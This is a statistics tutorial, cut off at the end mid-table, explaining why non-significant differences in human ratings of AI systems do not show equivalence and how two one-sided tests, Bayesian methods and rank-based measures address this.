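# Equivalence and non-inferiority tests for human ratings in AI evaluation

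## Why a non-significant difference does not show sameness

An equivalence test is a statistical test that supports the claim that two quantities differ by less than an amount the researcher fixed in advance. A non-inferiority test supports the weaker claim that one quantity is not worse than the other by that amount or more. Both come from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper medicine works as well as an established one. AI developers have the same need when they swap in a smaller model or add a safety filter and want to report that users are as satisfied as before.

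Often the evidence is a set of human ratings from two conditions, say a new assistant and the current one. Each rater reads an output or finishes a conversation, then picks a number from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, and the study compares the ratings for the two conditions. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 recent computational-linguistics papers that used people to judge long generated texts. They found that 22% used a Likert scale (graded answers, typically from strong disagreement to strong agreement) and 21% used a numeric scale. Among the papers that reported the number of annotators, the median was three.

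Studies in which people rate a system they have just used tend to have more raters, though still not many. The median user study at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, had 20 participants, according to a 2016 count cited in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026). Some studies are smaller. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) describes a trial of an AI shopping adviser with seven people, which suited the trial's aim of finding usability problems.

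### A small data set and its t-test

In an invented example, ten people rate a new assistant and ten others rate the current one. Each person gives one rating from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New assistant | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 1.15 |
| Current assistant | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 4.8 | 1.03 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings scatter around their mean. A little over one point is ordinary for a seven-point scale. For example, it was 1.3 when the seven people in the shopping-adviser trial rated their own knowledge of laptops. Taking a mean assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, but these ratings are ordinal, which means the categories have an order but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7.

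The new assistant is ahead by 0.2 points. With other raters the gap would have come out differently, so the usual next step is a difference test, an ordinary significance test whose null hypothesis is that there is no difference. Here the null hypothesis is that the two means would be equal if everyone who might have rated the assistants had done so. Welch's t-test, which does not assume that the two groups have the same spread, divides the observed gap by its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in that gap:

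t = (5.0 − 4.8) / √(1.15²/10 + 1.03²/10) = 0.2 / 0.49 ≈ 0.41

Interpreting this t value also requires the degrees of freedom, which grow with the sample and are about 17.8 here. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis is true. For these ratings it is about 0.69. Researchers reject the null hypothesis when p falls below alpha, a threshold they choose beforehand, nearly always 0.05. With alpha at 0.05, they will report a difference in at most about 5% of the cases where none exists.

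That test was two-sided, so a gap in either direction would have counted against the null hypothesis. In a one-sided test, only a gap in one direction counts. If the null hypothesis is that the new assistant is no better than the current one, the one-sided p is half as large, about 0.34, which is still far from 0.05.

The null hypothesis can be a difference other than zero. One can assume a true difference of half a point, or a full point, subtract it from the observed 0.2 and run the same test again.

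| Supposed true difference (new minus current) | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.025 |
| −0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| +0.5 | 0.55 |
| +1.0 | 0.12 |
| +1.5 | 0.016 |

The 95% confidence interval contains every hypothesized difference that the test does not reject at the 0.05 level. In the long run, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true difference. For these data the interval runs from about −0.83 to 1.23, so it includes zero, a full-point advantage for the new assistant, and a loss of three quarters of a point. Zero fits the ratings better than a full point does, but if we could conclude from p = 0.69 for a difference of zero that the assistants are equal, we could also conclude from p = 0.12 for a difference of one point that the new one is a full point better.

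The sample was too small to reliably detect a true difference of one point or less. The power of a test is the probability that it reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. With ten raters per group and this much variation in the ratings, a difference test has about 49% power if the true difference is a full point and about 16% if it is half a point. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 20 raters per group for the full point and about 77 for the half point.

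### Reading p above 0.05 as "no difference"

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that there is no difference. Lakens (2017) writes in *Equivalence Tests* that when p exceeds alpha, the only formally correct conclusion is that the data are not surprising if the null hypothesis is true. That conclusion concerns only one candidate value, a difference of zero. In a small study, the data would be equally unsurprising under many other values.

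Suppose 100 people had rated each assistant instead of ten, with the ratings in the same proportions. The gap would still be 0.2 and would still not be significant (p ≈ 0.18), but the interval would run from −0.09 to 0.49, which would rule out a difference of a full point. Neither study finds a significant difference, yet the smaller one provides almost no evidence of sameness and the larger one comes fairly close to showing it. A non-significant result is therefore not enough by itself to show sameness.

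Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, make the same point with heart rates. Two small groups differ non-significantly (Welch p = 0.28), which does not justify writing that heart rate did not differ. If three beats per minute is the largest difference that can be ignored, the data support neither a difference nor its absence. In a second pair of groups, with many more measurements, the difference is again non-significant, but an equivalence test supports equivalence within the same three-beat limit.

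*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) states that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable", and the study's registration ruled out in advance any reading of a failed difference test as equivalence. For human preference judgments, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) advises treating a failure to reject the null hypothesis, in many cases, as a sign of too little data, and reporting the smallest margin that the study could have detected. The conference abstract *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* also calls for proper equivalence tests. It reports three comparisons between pairs of measurement conditions, on a benchmark of 198 science questions, as inconclusive rather than as equivalent.

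The error persists. Tavakoli, Bankey and Bravo (2026), in *LLM-based Models for Detecting Emerging Topics in Service Feedback*, built a system that sorts taxpayers' comments into 13 categories of service quality. To check it, they compared a model's scores with tax officers' scores on 51 category assignments from ten comments. A t-test comparing the model with the officer who disagreed with it most gave t = −1.968 and p = 0.085. They concluded that the model's classifications were "statistically indistinguishable" from the experts'.

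A p of 0.085 is poor support for that. If model and officer gave the same scores on average, a gap this large would turn up in only about one study in twelve. The printed p also doesn't fit 51 pairs, for which a t of −1.968 gives about 0.055. It matches about 8 degrees of freedom, as if there had been nine pairs. Tavakoli and colleagues defend their sample by the rule of thumb that more than 30 observations are enough for the central limit theorem, but that rule concerns the shape of a mean's distribution, not how small a difference the test could detect. The 51 assignments also come from only ten texts, so they are not independent observations. By the paper's description, the model in this comparison was the one that had agreed least with the officers' own labels, matching them on about 24% of comments. That figure is not a clean measure of disagreement, since officers could give each comment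 only one category and the model could give several, but it still casts some doubt on "indistinguishable".

A more careful study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), makes a subtler mistake. It tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat before an urgent-care appointment. For each of 98 patients, three physicians used five-point scales to rate the list of possible diagnoses and the management plan from both AMIE and the treating clinician, without knowing the source. The analysis used the median of the three ratings. Clinicians' plans scored significantly higher on practicality (p = 0.003) and cost effectiveness (p = 0.004). The differences were not significant for the diagnoses (p = 0.6), the appropriateness of the plan (p = 0.1) or its safety (p = 1.0).

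The results section correctly reports these last three results as showing no significant difference. The discussion, however, presents them as showing that AMIE and the clinicians had "overall similar quality" and that their plans were similar in safety and appropriateness. Side-by-side comparisons by the same raters also pointed towards similarity, so the claim does not rest on three p-values alone. But the analysis plan contained no equivalence test, and the researchers chose the number of patients based on feasibility.

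Brodeur and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests (five here), up to a maximum of 1. The correction reduces the risk of reporting differences that don't exist, but by raising p-values it also makes it easier to claim sameness on the basis of high p-values. If the printed p-values already include the correction, as the methods imply, the 0.1 for appropriateness was originally about 0.02, which on its own would have counted as a significant difference.

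Small studies can avoid these mistakes. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave ten people an AI tool that turns plain questions into database queries, and had ten others write the queries by hand. The AI group answered 46% of the questions correctly and the other group 64%, with p = 0.08. The p-value was almost the same as in the tax study, but Ipeirotis and Zheng interpreted it in the opposite way. Their interval for the difference ran from 39 percentage points worse to 2 points better with the AI tool, so they wrote that the data "cannot rule out a substantial accuracy loss". They also compared how often users in the two groups hesitated, got frustrated or checked the database's structure. They found no significant differences and described this as "no detectable difference at this N", not as equivalence. Detecting the largest of those differences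 with 80% power would have required about 52 people per group, and detecting the smaller ones would have required hundreds.

Of the papers that Mei and colleagues read, only 9% reported any statistical metrics for their human evaluation, and none used a power analysis to choose its sample size. When a paper in this literature reports "no significant difference", readers usually can't tell how large a difference the study could have detected.

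Psychologists have also treated non-significant results as evidence of no effect. Lakens found 108 articles in *Social Psychological and Personality Science*, up to August 2016, that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test. He also cited a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* accepted the null hypothesis.

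A later count found a higher rate of this error. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result, drawn from ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 81% treated the result as the absence of an effect, and that about 5% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed an effect. They counted phrases like "the groups were similar" as the same error, which would include the AMIE paper, though articles with only such soft wording made up 7% of the total. Two coders agreed on whether a statement was a misinterpretation 79% of the time, and the lead authors settled the rest. The change between 2009 and 2021 was not significant, but this does not show that the rate stayed the same. The odds of the error in 2021 were 0.78 times those in 2009, with an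 interval from 0.48 to 1.28, so the odds could have halved.

### Different, equivalent, not worse

Researchers comparing two sets of ratings may want to show that the sets differ, that they are equivalent, or that the new condition is not worse. A difference test can support only the first claim. Its null hypothesis is that the two sets are equal, and a small or noisy study may fail to reject that hypothesis even when they differ.

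To claim equivalence, a researcher needs enough data to reject the null hypothesis that the difference is large enough to matter. The researcher must therefore decide how large a difference would matter on this scale and for this purpose, which a difference test does not require. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), then tests whether the difference lies between a limit below zero and a limit above it. A small, noisy study fails to show equivalence under this procedure, which is the correct result.

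"Not worse" is a different claim from "equivalent", and often the one a developer means. If a new assistant were a full point better than the current one, the two would not be equivalent, but that would be no reason to avoid replacing the current one. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which studies whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, compares the two claims in a simulation. Under the original rule, which requires only that the model be not worse than the humans, a simulated model that was better than the humans passed 98.4% of the time. Under an equivalence rule, with everything else unchanged, it passed 3.0% of the time. This was the correct behavior for an equivalence rule, since a better model does differ from the humans. The equivalence rule also needed substantially more rated items than the non-inferiority rule.

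## How the two one-sided tests work

To run the two one-sided tests (TOST), the researcher first fixes two equivalence bounds, a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and treats any difference between them as too small to matter. The hypotheses are the reverse of those in a difference test:

- Null hypothesis: the true difference is at or below L, or at or above U.
- Alternative hypothesis: the true difference lies between L and U.

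In the running example, the difference is the new assistant's mean rating minus the current one's. The margin is one point, so the bounds are −1 and +1. A later section covers how to justify the margin.

### From the power approach to TOST

The method began in drug research, where a company that wants to sell a generic version of a medicine has to show that, on average, about as much of the drug reaches the blood as with the original. In the 1980s many analysts used an ordinary difference test for this. If they found no significant difference, and they estimated that the test had at least 80% power to detect a difference as large as the bound, they declared the two versions equivalent.

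Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed a flaw in the older method, which he called the power approach. It declares equivalence when the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough. This is better than relying on a non-significant result alone, because it excludes the noisiest studies, but it can also reject a study for being more precise. In one of his examples, the bounds are −20 and +20 units and the observed difference is 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is just high enough, so the power approach declares equivalence. If the standard error is 2, the difference is significant, so the power approach does not declare equivalence, even though the second study gives much stronger evidence that the difference is inside the bounds.

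The power approach also has no fixed error rate. Many users assumed it would wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time, because the difference test used that threshold. Schuirmann calculated that the worst-case error rate was 6% with 10 degrees of freedom and about 10% with 50, rising towards 20% as studies grew.

He recommended TOST instead. The null hypothesis has two parts, "at or below L" and "at or above U", and an ordinary one-sided t-test can test each one. Researchers conclude equivalence only if they reject both parts.

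### The two t-tests on the running data

Each test subtracts its bound from the observed difference and divides by the standard error:

t_L = (M₁ − M₂ − L) / SE

t_U = (M₁ − M₂ − U) / SE

SE = √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂)

M, SD and n are the mean, standard deviation and size of each group. This is the Welch standard error from the first section, with the same 17.8 degrees of freedom. Tomek and colleagues use the Welch version by default for both equivalence and difference tests. With alpha at 0.05, the critical value is 1.74, so the researcher concludes equivalence if t_L is at least 1.74 and t_U is at most −1.74.

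For the ten ratings per group, the standard error is 0.49 and the results are:

t_L = (0.2 + 1) / 0.49 = 2.45, p ≈ 0.012

t_U = (0.2 − 1) / 0.49 = −1.63, p ≈ 0.06

The first test rejects the possibility that the new assistant is worse by a full point or more. The second doesn't quite reject the possibility that it is better by a full point or more, so the study doesn't show equivalence. If the new assistant were a full point better, about 6% of studies this size would find a gap of 0.2 or less. The two p-values are half the two-sided values that the first section gave for supposed differences of −1 and +1, because each test is one-sided.

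Both tests must reject, so the larger p-value determines the result. Statistical software reports it as the p-value of the whole procedure, according to the manual page *TOST Equivalence Test* for the SAS package. Here it is 0.06, which doesn't mean that the assistants differ by a point. Schuirmann states that a failure to reject is inconclusive and that a further study of the same two products could still establish equivalence.

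The failed test was meant to rule out the new assistant being much better. A developer who would welcome such an improvement has no reason to run this test, and a later section covers tests that use only one bound.

Lakens gives an example with a large enough sample. An earlier experiment had found that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments harsher. In a replication, 95 people in the control group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale and 89 in the organic-food group averaged 5.22. With bounds of ±0.384 points, t_L was 3.14 and t_U was −2.69, and the larger p-value was 0.004. The margin is much smaller than the one-point margin above, but the standard error is only 0.13, so both tests reject their null hypotheses.

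A difference test and an equivalence test have different null hypotheses, so a researcher can run both on the same data. Either, both or neither may reject. The running data would show three of these outcomes as the study grew, if the ratings kept the same proportions.

| Raters per group | 90% interval for the difference | Difference test, p | TOST with bounds ±1, p | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
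| 10 | −0.65 to 1.05 | 0.69 | 0.06 | Undetermined |
| 100 | −0.04 to 0.44 | 0.18 | below 0.001 | Equivalent |
| 1,000 | 0.12 to 0.28 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | Different and equivalent |

In the last row, the new assistant is reliably ahead, but by an amount the researcher decided beforehand was too small to matter. The remaining outcome, different and not equivalent, would occur with ten raters per group if the gap were 1.2 points instead of 0.2.

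### The 90% interval

A confidence interval gives the same decision. The test against the lower bound rejects when the observed difference minus 1.74 standard errors is above L, and the test against the upper bound rejects when the observed difference plus 1.74 standard errors is below U. Both tests therefore reject exactly when the whole interval between those two values lies between L and U. Here the interval is 0.2 ± 1.74 × 0.49, or −0.65 to 1.05. Its upper end is above the upper bound of +1, so the test against that bound does not reject.

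The interval is 90% because the two one-sided tests each put 5% in one tail, leaving 90% in the middle. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so requiring it to fit between the bounds would amount to running both tests at 2.5%, which is stricter than the stated alpha.

For a t-test on a difference in means, a 5% equivalence test corresponds exactly to a 90% confidence interval. But Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, call it a misconception that equivalence tests with error rate alpha generally correspond to intervals with coverage of 1 − 2 × alpha. The 5% error rate comes from the two tests and should not be inferred from the 90% coverage.

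One can also construct a 95% interval that always leads to the same conclusion as TOST by taking the 90% interval and, if it doesn't contain zero, extending it until it does. If the true difference is above zero, the extended interval can miss it only when its upper end is too low, which happens 5% of the time. If the true difference is below zero, the interval can miss it only when its lower end is too high, which also happens 5% of the time. Because this interval always contains zero, it can't be used to show a difference.

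### Why two tests at 5% need no correction

Researchers who run several tests usually correct for their number, as the AMIE trial did with its Bonferroni correction. TOST runs two tests, each at the full 5% level, with no correction. Berger and Hsu justify this by treating TOST as an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union of two possibilities, that the difference is too low or that it is too high, and the researcher rejects it only at the intersection of two events, when both tests reject.

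Suppose first that the new assistant is truly one point better, so the true difference equals the upper bound. The researcher claims equivalence only if both tests reject. The null hypothesis of the test against the upper bound is true in this case, so that test rejects wrongly 5% of the time. The two tests cannot both reject more often than that one does, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5%. If the new assistant is better by more than a point, the chance is smaller still.

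If it is instead a full point worse, the same reasoning applies, except that the test against the lower bound would have to give the wrong result. The true difference cannot be at or beyond both bounds at once, so the two 5% risks never add up.

A Bonferroni correction is meant for the opposite situation, where a single rejection among several tests is enough for a claim.

The argument extends to several outcomes. If a study claims that two assistants are equivalent in helpfulness, clarity and tone, all six one-sided tests must reject, and each can still run at 5%. If it would report equivalence on whichever scales passed, it needs a correction for multiple testing. Many drug regulators use the stricter form and require a generic to match the original in both total exposure and peak concentration, as Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average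 Equivalence Testing*. Requiring every outcome to pass reduces power, and the paper proposes an adjusted threshold that recovers some of it. In its simulations, the adjusted procedure improved on ordinary TOST in nearly every setting and still kept the rate of false equivalence claims below 5%.

### Why TOST is conservative in small samples

The argument above shows that false claims of equivalence occur at most 5% of the time. In small studies, both false and correct claims of equivalence occur less often than that.

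Suppose again that the true difference is exactly +1, with bounds of ±1. In a large study, the test against the lower bound almost certainly rejects, because the true difference is two points above that bound. The false-claim rate then depends almost entirely on the upper test and is practically 5%. In a small study, the lower test can also fail to reject, even though its null hypothesis is far from true. Sometimes this happens in samples where the upper test has wrongly rejected, which prevents a false claim. With a true standard error of 0.49, the false-claim rate is about 4%.

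Schuirmann measures a study's sensitivity by dividing the width of the equivalence interval by the true standard error of the difference. Once this ratio reaches 5 or 6, the actual error rate is almost the same as the nominal one. In the running example, the ratio is about 2 / 0.49 = 4.1. Schuirmann calculated that with a ratio of 4 and 40 degrees of freedom, the chance of concluding equivalence is slightly below 25% even when there is no true difference.

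In the running example, the 90% interval is 1.70 points wide and has to fit between bounds of ±1, which are 2 points apart. With this much scatter, the two means can differ by at most 0.15 if the test is to show equivalence. Means of ten ratings move in steps of 0.1, so the difference would have to be 0 or 0.1. With bounds of ±0.5, even identical means could not show equivalence, because the interval would be wider than the distance between the bounds.

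Statisticians call TOST biased for this reason. In an unbiased test, the chance of a correct claim is never lower than the permitted rate of false claims. Under TOST, the chance of correctly claiming equivalence can fall below the permitted 5%, and *Unbiased Bioequivalence Test* notes that it goes to zero as the variance grows, even if the true difference is zero.

More powerful tests exist. Hauck and Anderson proposed one in the 1980s whose p-value is the larger one-sided p-value minus the smaller. For the running data that is 0.060 − 0.012 = 0.048, which would count as equivalence. For very small samples, Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, recommend the "optimal test". Its p-value is the probability of observing a gap at least as close to zero as the actual one, in either direction, if the true difference were as large as the margin. For a gap of 0.2 and a margin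 of 1, this is about 0.044, also below 0.05. The two calculations are nearly the same, but Hauck and Anderson's uses the t distribution and the optimal test uses the normal distribution.

So the verdict on the running data depends on which equivalence test one runs. If the two one-sided p-values were 0.44 and 0.40, the study would have failed badly against both bounds, but Hauck and Anderson's test would declare equivalence because the p-values differ by only 0.04. The optimal test shares this feature, and Campbell and Gustafson point out that some observed difference is always small enough to pass it, however narrow the margin. Schuirmann objected to Hauck and Anderson's test because "there is such a thing as an inadequate study" and such a study should have no chance of showing equivalence. He granted that their test has real advantages when the sensitivity ratio is between about 2 or 3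 and 5, as it is in the running data.

The optimal test is also less accurate with ten raters per group, because the normal distribution treats the estimated standard error as exact. With 18 degrees of freedom, a one-sided 5% test then wrongly rejects the null hypothesis about 5.9% of the time. Lakens judges that the newer tests' small gain in power doesn't justify their added complexity. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* reports that TOST remains the most common choice. A researcher can use another test but has to say so before seeing the data. Switching after TOST gives a p-value of 0.06 would undo the error control that either test provides.

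### How many raters an equivalence test needs

The required sample follows from the rule that the 90% interval must fit between the bounds. Write d for the margin in standard deviations and suppose that the true difference is zero. The observed difference, also in standard deviations, then varies around zero with a standard error of √(2/n), where n is the number of raters per group. Three steps lead to the formula:

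1. Equivalence requires the observed difference to be closer to zero than d − z_α × √(2/n), where z_α is the normal critical value, 1.645 for alpha = 0.05.
2. The observed difference can miss that range on either side. To keep the total chance of missing at β (20% for 80% power), each side may have only β/2. This means that the limit in step 1 has to be z_β/2 standard errors from zero, and for 80% power z_β/2 is 1.282.
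3. Setting d − z_α × √(2/n) equal to z_β/2 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2(z_α + z_β/2)² / d²

For a margin of half a standard deviation, this is 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.25, or about 69 raters per group. The exact calculation in Lakens's table, which uses the t distribution, gives 70.

A single one-sided test needs a smaller sample than the pair. It can fail on only one side, so the full 20% false-negative rate is assigned to that side, and z_β = 0.842 replaces 1.282. The formula becomes n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / d², which gives about 50 per group for a margin of half a standard deviation.

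| Margin in standard deviations | TOST, raters per group | One-sided test, raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 429 | 310 |
| 0.3 | 191 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 20 |

The TOST column gives Lakens's exact figures for 80% power. The other column comes from the normal formula, which can underestimate the required sample by about one rater. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the required sample in both columns.

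In the running data, the standard deviation is about 1.1 points, so a one-point margin is about 0.91 standard deviations. With that margin, TOST would need 21 or 22 raters per group, close to the 20 that a difference test would need to detect a full point. With a half-point margin, TOST would need more than 80 per group.

All these figures assume that the two conditions are truly identical. If the new assistant is half a point better, it is still equivalent under bounds of ±1, but the true difference is only half a point from the upper bound, so the study needs about 60 raters per group instead of about 21. A researcher who expects a small true difference should include it in the sample size calculation.

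It is safer to state the margin in rating points than in standard deviations. A margin in standard deviations is convenient for planning, but Campbell and Gustafson point out that the test is invalid if the margin depends on the standard deviation observed in the same data, because a hypothesis cannot depend on the sample used to test it.

### Bayesian alternatives

TOST limits how often researchers wrongly claim equivalence over many studies, but it doesn't give the probability that the two assistants being compared are equivalent. Bayesian methods can give that probability because they start with a prior, a distribution that describes which differences were plausible before the study, and update it with the data to get a posterior.

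One Bayesian rule uses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), whose limits serve as the equivalence bounds. The psychologist John Kruschke describes it in detail in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values* (2018). The researcher takes the 95% highest density interval, the range that holds the most credible 95% of the posterior, and accepts equivalence if the whole interval lies inside the region, rejects it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise withholds judgment.

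Assuming a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible, and equal spread in the two groups, the data in the running example give a probability of about 93% that the true difference lies between −1 and +1. Many people want this probability, but TOST doesn't provide it. The result is still undecided under Kruschke's rule because the 95% interval, from −0.83 to 1.23, extends past +1.

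The other approach is the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. If the Bayes factor for equivalence is 10, the data are ten times as likely with equivalence as without it. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds, so if someone thought equivalence twice as likely as not, a Bayes factor of 24 would raise the odds to 48 to 1. The *baymedr* software (Linde and van Ravenzwaaij, 2019) computes Bayes factors for equivalence and non-inferiority designs.

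Linde and van Ravenzwaaij see two main advantages of Bayes factors over TOST. First, a Bayes factor can favor either hypothesis, so it can separate evidence against equivalence from a lack of data. It can also test a difference of exactly zero, which TOST cannot do because it needs an interval. Second, a Bayes factor can be updated as ratings arrive, while a significance test requires a sampling plan fixed in advance. A researcher who gets p = 0.06 from ten raters per group may not recruit five more and test again without a correction, and Linde and van Ravenzwaaij report that researchers rarely apply one. Even with a Bayes factor, stopping at a favorable moment affects how often one makes false claims in the long run.

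Researchers disagree about whether the Bayes factor is also better at finding equivalence. In *Decisions about equivalence* (2023), Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared TOST, the ROPE rule and the Bayes factor in simulations, and recommended the Bayes factor because the other two rarely detected equivalence in fairly small samples. Campbell and Gustafson replied that the methods had different error rates. With a margin of 0.1, the Bayes factor at its usual thresholds falsely declared equivalence more than 60% of the time. When they reran the simulations with each Bayesian method adjusted to a 5% error rate, the Bayes factor, the ROPE rule and the optimal test performed almost identically, and TOST did worse when the sample or the margin was small. Reaching 5% required a Bayes factor threshold between 4 and 196, depending on the setting, whereas researchers usually use 3 or 10.

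In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, Linde and colleagues answered that this has little bearing on practice, since people use the typical thresholds without calibrating them. That is a fair description, but it also means that a Bayes factor above 3 should not be read as carrying TOST's 5% guarantee. Campbell and Gustafson's simulations also don't settle which method suits a study with ten raters per group, because their smallest groups had 50.

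*Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*, by Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues, treats Bayes factors and equivalence tests as useful tools that rest on different concepts and sometimes lead to different conclusions. Lakens suggests reporting them side by side. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, raised a more basic objection, that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision and a coherent analysis has to include the losses from each possible mistake. In his simple example trial, this analysis gave a seriously different result from the usual significance tests. A developer choosing between two assistants faces the same kind of decision, and TOST accounts for the losses only through the choice of bounds and alpha.

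## What a difference between two sets of ordered ratings can mean

So far, the equivalence bounds have applied to the difference between two mean ratings. The location shift and the relative effect are also common measures of difference for ordinal ratings. The three measures rely on different assumptions about the rating scale, and which assistant is ahead can depend on the measure, so a researcher has to choose one before setting bounds.

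### Three measures of difference

The difference in means, the measure used so far, assumes equal steps between ratings. In the running data, the new assistant has one fewer 4, one more 5, one fewer 6 and one more 7 than the current one. The gap of 0.2 is therefore the step from 4 to 5 plus the step from 6 to 7, divided by ten raters. If raters see the step from 6 to 7 as three times as large as the others, the gap becomes 0.4. No choice of step sizes puts the current assistant ahead, but the size of the gap depends on them.

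A location shift is a constant Δ that turns one distribution into the other when added to every value:

P(new ≤ x) = P(current ≤ x − Δ) for every x

If this holds, the means, the medians and all the other percentiles differ by Δ. This is a stronger assumption than a difference in means requires, because the two distributions must also have the same shape. *Optimal sample size planning for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney test* (Happ, Bathke and Brunner, 2018) gives an example from epilepsy where it fails. Two fewer seizures would be very good for a patient who has three, but not much help to one who has 20 or more.

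On a rating form, a shift has to be a whole number, because raters can only choose whole numbers. An upward shift is also impossible if some ratings are already in the top category, and a downward shift is impossible if some are already in the bottom one. In the running data, the current assistant's ratings cover four categories and the new one's cover five, so no shift fits exactly. Software will still estimate one, usually as the median of all 100 differences between a rating of the new assistant and a rating of the current one, which is 0 here.

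The relative effect is the probability that a random rating from one group exceeds a random rating from the other, with ties counted as half:

p = P(new > current) + ½ P(new = current)

Of the 100 possible pairs in the running example, the new assistant wins 42, ties 25 and loses 33. Counting each tie as half a win, the relative effect is (42 + 12.5) / 100 = 0.545. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither group tends to have higher ratings. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* (Nowak, Mütze and Konietschke, 2022) also divides the relative effect by its complement to get the "win odds", here 0.545 / 0.455, or about 1.2.

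The relative effect uses only the order of the categories, so it would still be 0.545 if the 7 were relabeled as 70. The drawback is that a win by one category counts as much as a win by six.

### The Mann-Whitney test

The Mann-Whitney test is the usual difference test for ordinal ratings. It starts by ranking all 20 ratings together, regardless of assistant. Tied ratings each get the average of the ranks they occupy, called the mid-rank.

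| Rating | New assistant | Current assistant | Ranks occupied | Mid-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3–7 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 8–14 | 11 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 15–19 | 17 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The new assistant's ranks add up to 1.5 + 2 × 5 + 4 × 11 + 2 × 17 + 20 = 109.5. If all ten of its ratings were lower than every rating in the other set, they would have ranks 1 to 10, which add up to 55. Subtracting 55 from 109.5 gives the test statistic U = 54.5, which matches the earlier count of wins plus half the ties. Dividing U by the number of pairs, 100, gives the relative effect.

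If the choice of assistant made no difference to the ratings, every way of splitting the 20 ratings into two groups of ten would be equally likely. Across all those splits, U averages 50 and has a standard deviation of

√[ (n₁n₂ / 12) × (N + 1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N(N − 1))) ]

where N is the total number of ratings and t is the number that share each value. The term with t is the correction for ties. Here it lowers the standard deviation from 13.2 to 12.7. The observed U is 4.5 above 50. After the customary reduction of half a point, because U moves in steps while the normal curve is smooth, that is 4 / 12.7 = 0.31 standard deviations, and p is about 0.75. The t-test gave 0.69.

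With very few ratings, the test can't reach significance. Three raters per assistant give only 20 ways to split the six ratings between the two assistants, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 0.1, even if every rater of one assistant gives a higher score than every rater of the other.

### Why the test does not compare medians or means

The Mann-Whitney test compares medians under a location shift, when the two distributions have the same shape and differ only in position. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains that in all other situations the null hypothesis is a relative effect of 0.5, and that a difference in spread alone can give a small p-value when the means and medians are equal. Textbooks nevertheless often describe the test as a comparison of medians, and the tutorial *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* says that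 it examines differences between medians rather than means.

Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test as the default*, gives an example with four levels of improvement after therapy. In the control group, 40% of patients have no improvement and 60% have a slight one. In the treatment group, 60% have a slight improvement and 40% are free of symptoms. The median in both groups is "slight improvement", but a random treated patient does better than a random control patient 64% of the time and never does worse, which makes the relative effect 0.82. Karch also simulated two distributions with equal medians and different shapes. When the test was used to compare medians, its error rate rose towards 100% as the samples grew.

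The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test doesn't quite test the relative effect either, because its p-value comes from shuffling the group labels, which is valid only if the two distributions are identical under the null hypothesis. Identical distributions have a relative effect of 0.5, but so do two bell curves with the same centre and different widths. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (Grendár, 2025) calls the traditional hypothesis of identical distributions "erroneously too broad" and derives how the statistic behaves when the hypothesis is only that the relative effect is 0.5.

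The mismatch matters most when the groups differ in size. Karch simulated two normal distributions with the same centre, one twice as wide as the other, and made one group twice as large as the other. The test rejected about 9% of the time instead of 5%, regardless of sample size. Karch says the larger group had the wider spread, but this looks like a mistake, because the standard formulas give about 9% when the larger group has the narrower spread and about 3% when it has the wider one. Nowak and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated trials with 144 to 1,008 patients.

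### A case where the measures disagree

Suppose one assistant gets ten 4s and another gets seven 5s, two 2s and a 1. Both have a mean of 4.0, but if we pair each of the first assistant's ratings with each of the second's, the second assistant has the higher rating in 70 of the 100 pairs.

| Measure | Uneven minus steady | New minus current (running data) |
|---|---|---|
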